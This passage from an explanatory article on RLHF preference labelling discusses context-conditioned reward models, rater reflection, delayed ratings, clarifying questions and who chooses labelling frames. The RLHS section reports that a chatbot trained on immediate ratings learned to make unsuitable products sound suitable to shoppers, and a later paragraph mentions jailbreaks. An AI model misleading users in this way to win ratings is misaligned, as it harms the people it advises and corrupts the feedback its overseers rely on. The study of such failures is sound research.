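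Pitis and colleagues also prove that the error in the average gap is at most the sum of the error from mispredicting preferences within each context and the error from using the wrong weights. Even perfect predictions can therefore give the wrong average. For example, with gaps of 1.39 and −0.41, equal weights give an average of 0.49, but if the first context should have had a weight of 80%, the correct average is 1.03.

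### Do reward models pay attention to the context?

To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 comparisons in which changing the context reverses the preference. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A draft that stresses nutrition and history is better for a nutrition project, while one that stresses the economic benefits is better for a business competition.

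Without the context, every model scored about 50%, as the design guarantees. When the context was a sentence stating the criterion, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model reached 86.7%, and fine-tuning on similar examples raised this to 98.5%. When the context described the user's situation, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 74.9% to 96.2%. Reward models can therefore learn to use a stated context, at least when it makes the answer fairly obvious. In a check on 100 examples of each kind, people agreed with at least 95% of the synthetic labels.

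The results on real human choices are weaker. For 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, GPT-4 guessed the context from the prompt and the two answers. This raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy was 90.9% when GPT-4 could see the user's vote before writing the context, but that context could reveal the vote. The small gain when GPT-4 couldn't see the vote suggests that context is hard to reconstruct later, so someone needs to record it when the rater chooses.

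Some models did not follow even explicit instructions. Pitis and colleagues added a criterion that favored bad responses, so a model that followed it should have disagreed with most of the Chatbot Arena votes. The UltraRM reward model still agreed with 71.9% of them, compared with 51.8% for the fine-tuned Mistral model and 39.3% for GPT-4 Turbo. Before relying on a context-conditioned reward, a developer should check that changing the context changes the scores.

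### Asking for a considered judgment

Recording frames shows the developer how a rater's answers vary, but some of those answers may be hasty. The developer could instead help her reach a judgment that she would stand by. Wu recommends protocols in which raters state their criteria before they choose, but did not test one. Such a protocol could stop a rater from inventing a standard to justify the reply she liked at first glance. However, a list of criteria is also a frame. If a form lists accuracy, completeness and kindness, two of the three criteria concern information, which may lead her to favour the more informative reply. Raters who write their own criteria avoid this, but the developer then has to compare answers based on different standards.

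The developer can also return to the pairs on which a rater reversed her choice, show her the considerations on each side and ask her to decide again. The developer should not tell her which reply she chose before, because many of the participants in Wu's experiment defended a reply they had rejected. She should also review some pairs on which she was consistent. Otherwise, the developer won't learn whether reflection settles reversals or simply changes many answers.

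Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a third possibility, waiting to ask for a rating until the person has seen the consequences. They gave 200 people a shopping task with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Each person asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. One chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after simulated conversations, and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

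| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (purchases returned) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so they would not have shown which chatbot was better. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to make unsuitable products sound suitable. This is strong evidence that a first judgment can be a poor training target when it depends on a prediction the model can influence.

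This experiment is weaker evidence about constructed preferences. The later rating deserves more trust here because the shoppers had learned whether the television had 8K resolution, and their values did not have to change. The experiment also used ratings of single conversations, so it doesn't show how often people would reverse a choice between two replies. The training labels came from Llama 3.1 70B playing the shopper, although the final test used real people.

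Outcomes can mislead as well. If a chatbot recommends a lottery ticket and the ticket wins, the buyer will be delighted with the advice even though it was bad. Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes, so a developer could average over many of them instead of relying on one lucky result. The simulation may contain errors, but they argue that if the simulator doesn't see the conversation, the chatbot has no incentive to exploit those errors through what it tells the user.

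### Does the later answer have more authority?

There is good reason to replace a rater's first answer with a later one if the rater has learned something relevant in between, such as a product's resolution or a pharmacist's opinion on two medical replies. Replacing it is harder to justify without new information. Plott holds that practice and thought bring people closer to what they wanted all along. But if Slovic is right, the rater may have built a second preference from whatever stood out on the second page.

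A developer can test whether reflection helps by varying the wording both before and after it. Suppose a rater first picks the candid reply 80% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other. After she writes down her criteria, the figures are 66% and 62%. The wording now matters much less, which is some reason to prefer the later answers. If the figures were still 80% and 40%, reflection would have added to labeling costs without making her answers less dependent on the wording.

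Answers may converge only because the procedure pushes everyone the same way. Two forms that both ask "Have you considered the user's feelings?" would produce agreement in favour of kindness. Using different sets of prompts, some written by people who favour candour, would make the test more demanding. If the answers still converge, it seems reasonable to train on them, but if they don't, there may be no single answer to find.

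### Letting the model ask

The developer can then avoid setting a single ranking of the candid and kind replies while keeping the prompt in the training set, which filtering would remove. The reward model learns to favour a reply that asks what the user wants or offers both. Once the user has answered, the language model can follow the reward for the context that answer provides.

Asking users about their context helps more when preferences differ widely between contexts. Suppose half of grieving users are in a context where they prefer the candid reply 80% of the time, and the other half are in one where they prefer it 40% of the time. Always giving the candid reply suits 60% of them. Knowing the context raises this to only 70%, so asking may not be worth the interruption. If the figures were 95% and 5%, knowing the context would raise the share from 50% to 95%.

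Some evidence suggests that a little information about a user can make a reward model much better at predicting that user's choices. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose between responses as each user would, and then inferred each profile from some of those choices. Their reward model predicted 52.8% of the choices without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. But the simulated users had fixed tastes. A real user whose wishes change from day to day would have to be asked again, and using an old profile could be worse than using none.

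The wording of the model's question also frames the user's choice. "Would you like comfort or the truth?" makes comfort sound dishonest, while "Would you like to talk or get practical advice?" leaves out candour. Rewarding questions is difficult too, because someone has to decide when asking is better than answering. If raters decide by comparing a question with a direct answer, their choices may also depend on framing. A model rewarded too much for asking will ask unnecessary questions, even when the user only wants a recipe.

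In some cases, the user shouldn't have the final say. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model on HH that predicts a range of scores for each response, and found that they could use the range to detect where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Marking down responses with uncertain scores made the model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training. Someone who wants help with a dangerous request will say they prefer the helpful answer, so a cautious default is better in these cases than asking the user.

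### What a small reframed subset can reveal

Few developers can afford to collect every label under several frames. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items is useful, but they don't say how much testing is needed to improve the data. As a rough example, suppose a developer selects 500 pairs at random and has one rater judge each pair four times, twice under each of two wordings, with other work in between. That takes 2,000 judgments, equal to 2% of a dataset of 100,000 labels.

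If the pairs are independent, the difference between agreement within a wording and agreement across wordings would then have a standard error of about two percentage points. The developer could detect a difference of four or five points, which would mean that the change in wording typically moves a rater's choice probability by a little over 20 points. This test works even if the wordings shift different raters in opposite directions. Comparing the two average choice rates, which also has a standard error of about two points, shows whether the wording shifts choices overall.

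The results can guide how the developer handles the remaining labels. If the wording makes little difference, ordinary training or soft labels will do. If it matters mainly for personal advice, the developer can spend the rest of the budget on relabelling those pairs under randomised frames. With only 50 pairs per topic, the standard error rises to six or seven points, so the developer can reliably identify only the topics with large effects. The developer also can't use the subset to correct individual labels elsewhere in the dataset, or to measure the effect of a frame that nobody varied.

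### Who should decide which frames count?

At present, the people who write the labelling form usually decide which values it emphasises. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose their questions by ranked-choice voting among themselves, which is reasonable when the task is moving a van around a grid. But a few researchers have no special authority to decide how much weight an assistant should give to candour when it talks to bereaved people. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a political question about whose judgments count as human values.

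Developers can average out the effects of screen position and task order without public debate, because hardly anyone would defend a choice that depended on them. For differences between users' situations, developers can start with usage data, but the Pell Grant example shows why frequency shouldn't be the only consideration. When a frame brings out a real conflict of values, the developer should consult people who will live with the result, such as users and bereavement counsellors, and let users change the default where that is safe. Raters should have a say too, although Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how a system combines their answers may have an incentive to misreport them.

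Whoever decides, the developer should publish the frames and their weights, since outsiders can't challenge a weight they don't know about. Reporting how far the weights could move before the result changed also helps. In the example with choice rates of 80% and 40%, the candid reply stays ahead unless the second wording has more than 75% of the weight. Someone who would give that wording 40% of the weight and someone who would give it 70% therefore agree that the candid reply should score higher. They disagree only about the size of the gap, which would be 0.58 for the first person and 0.08 for the second.
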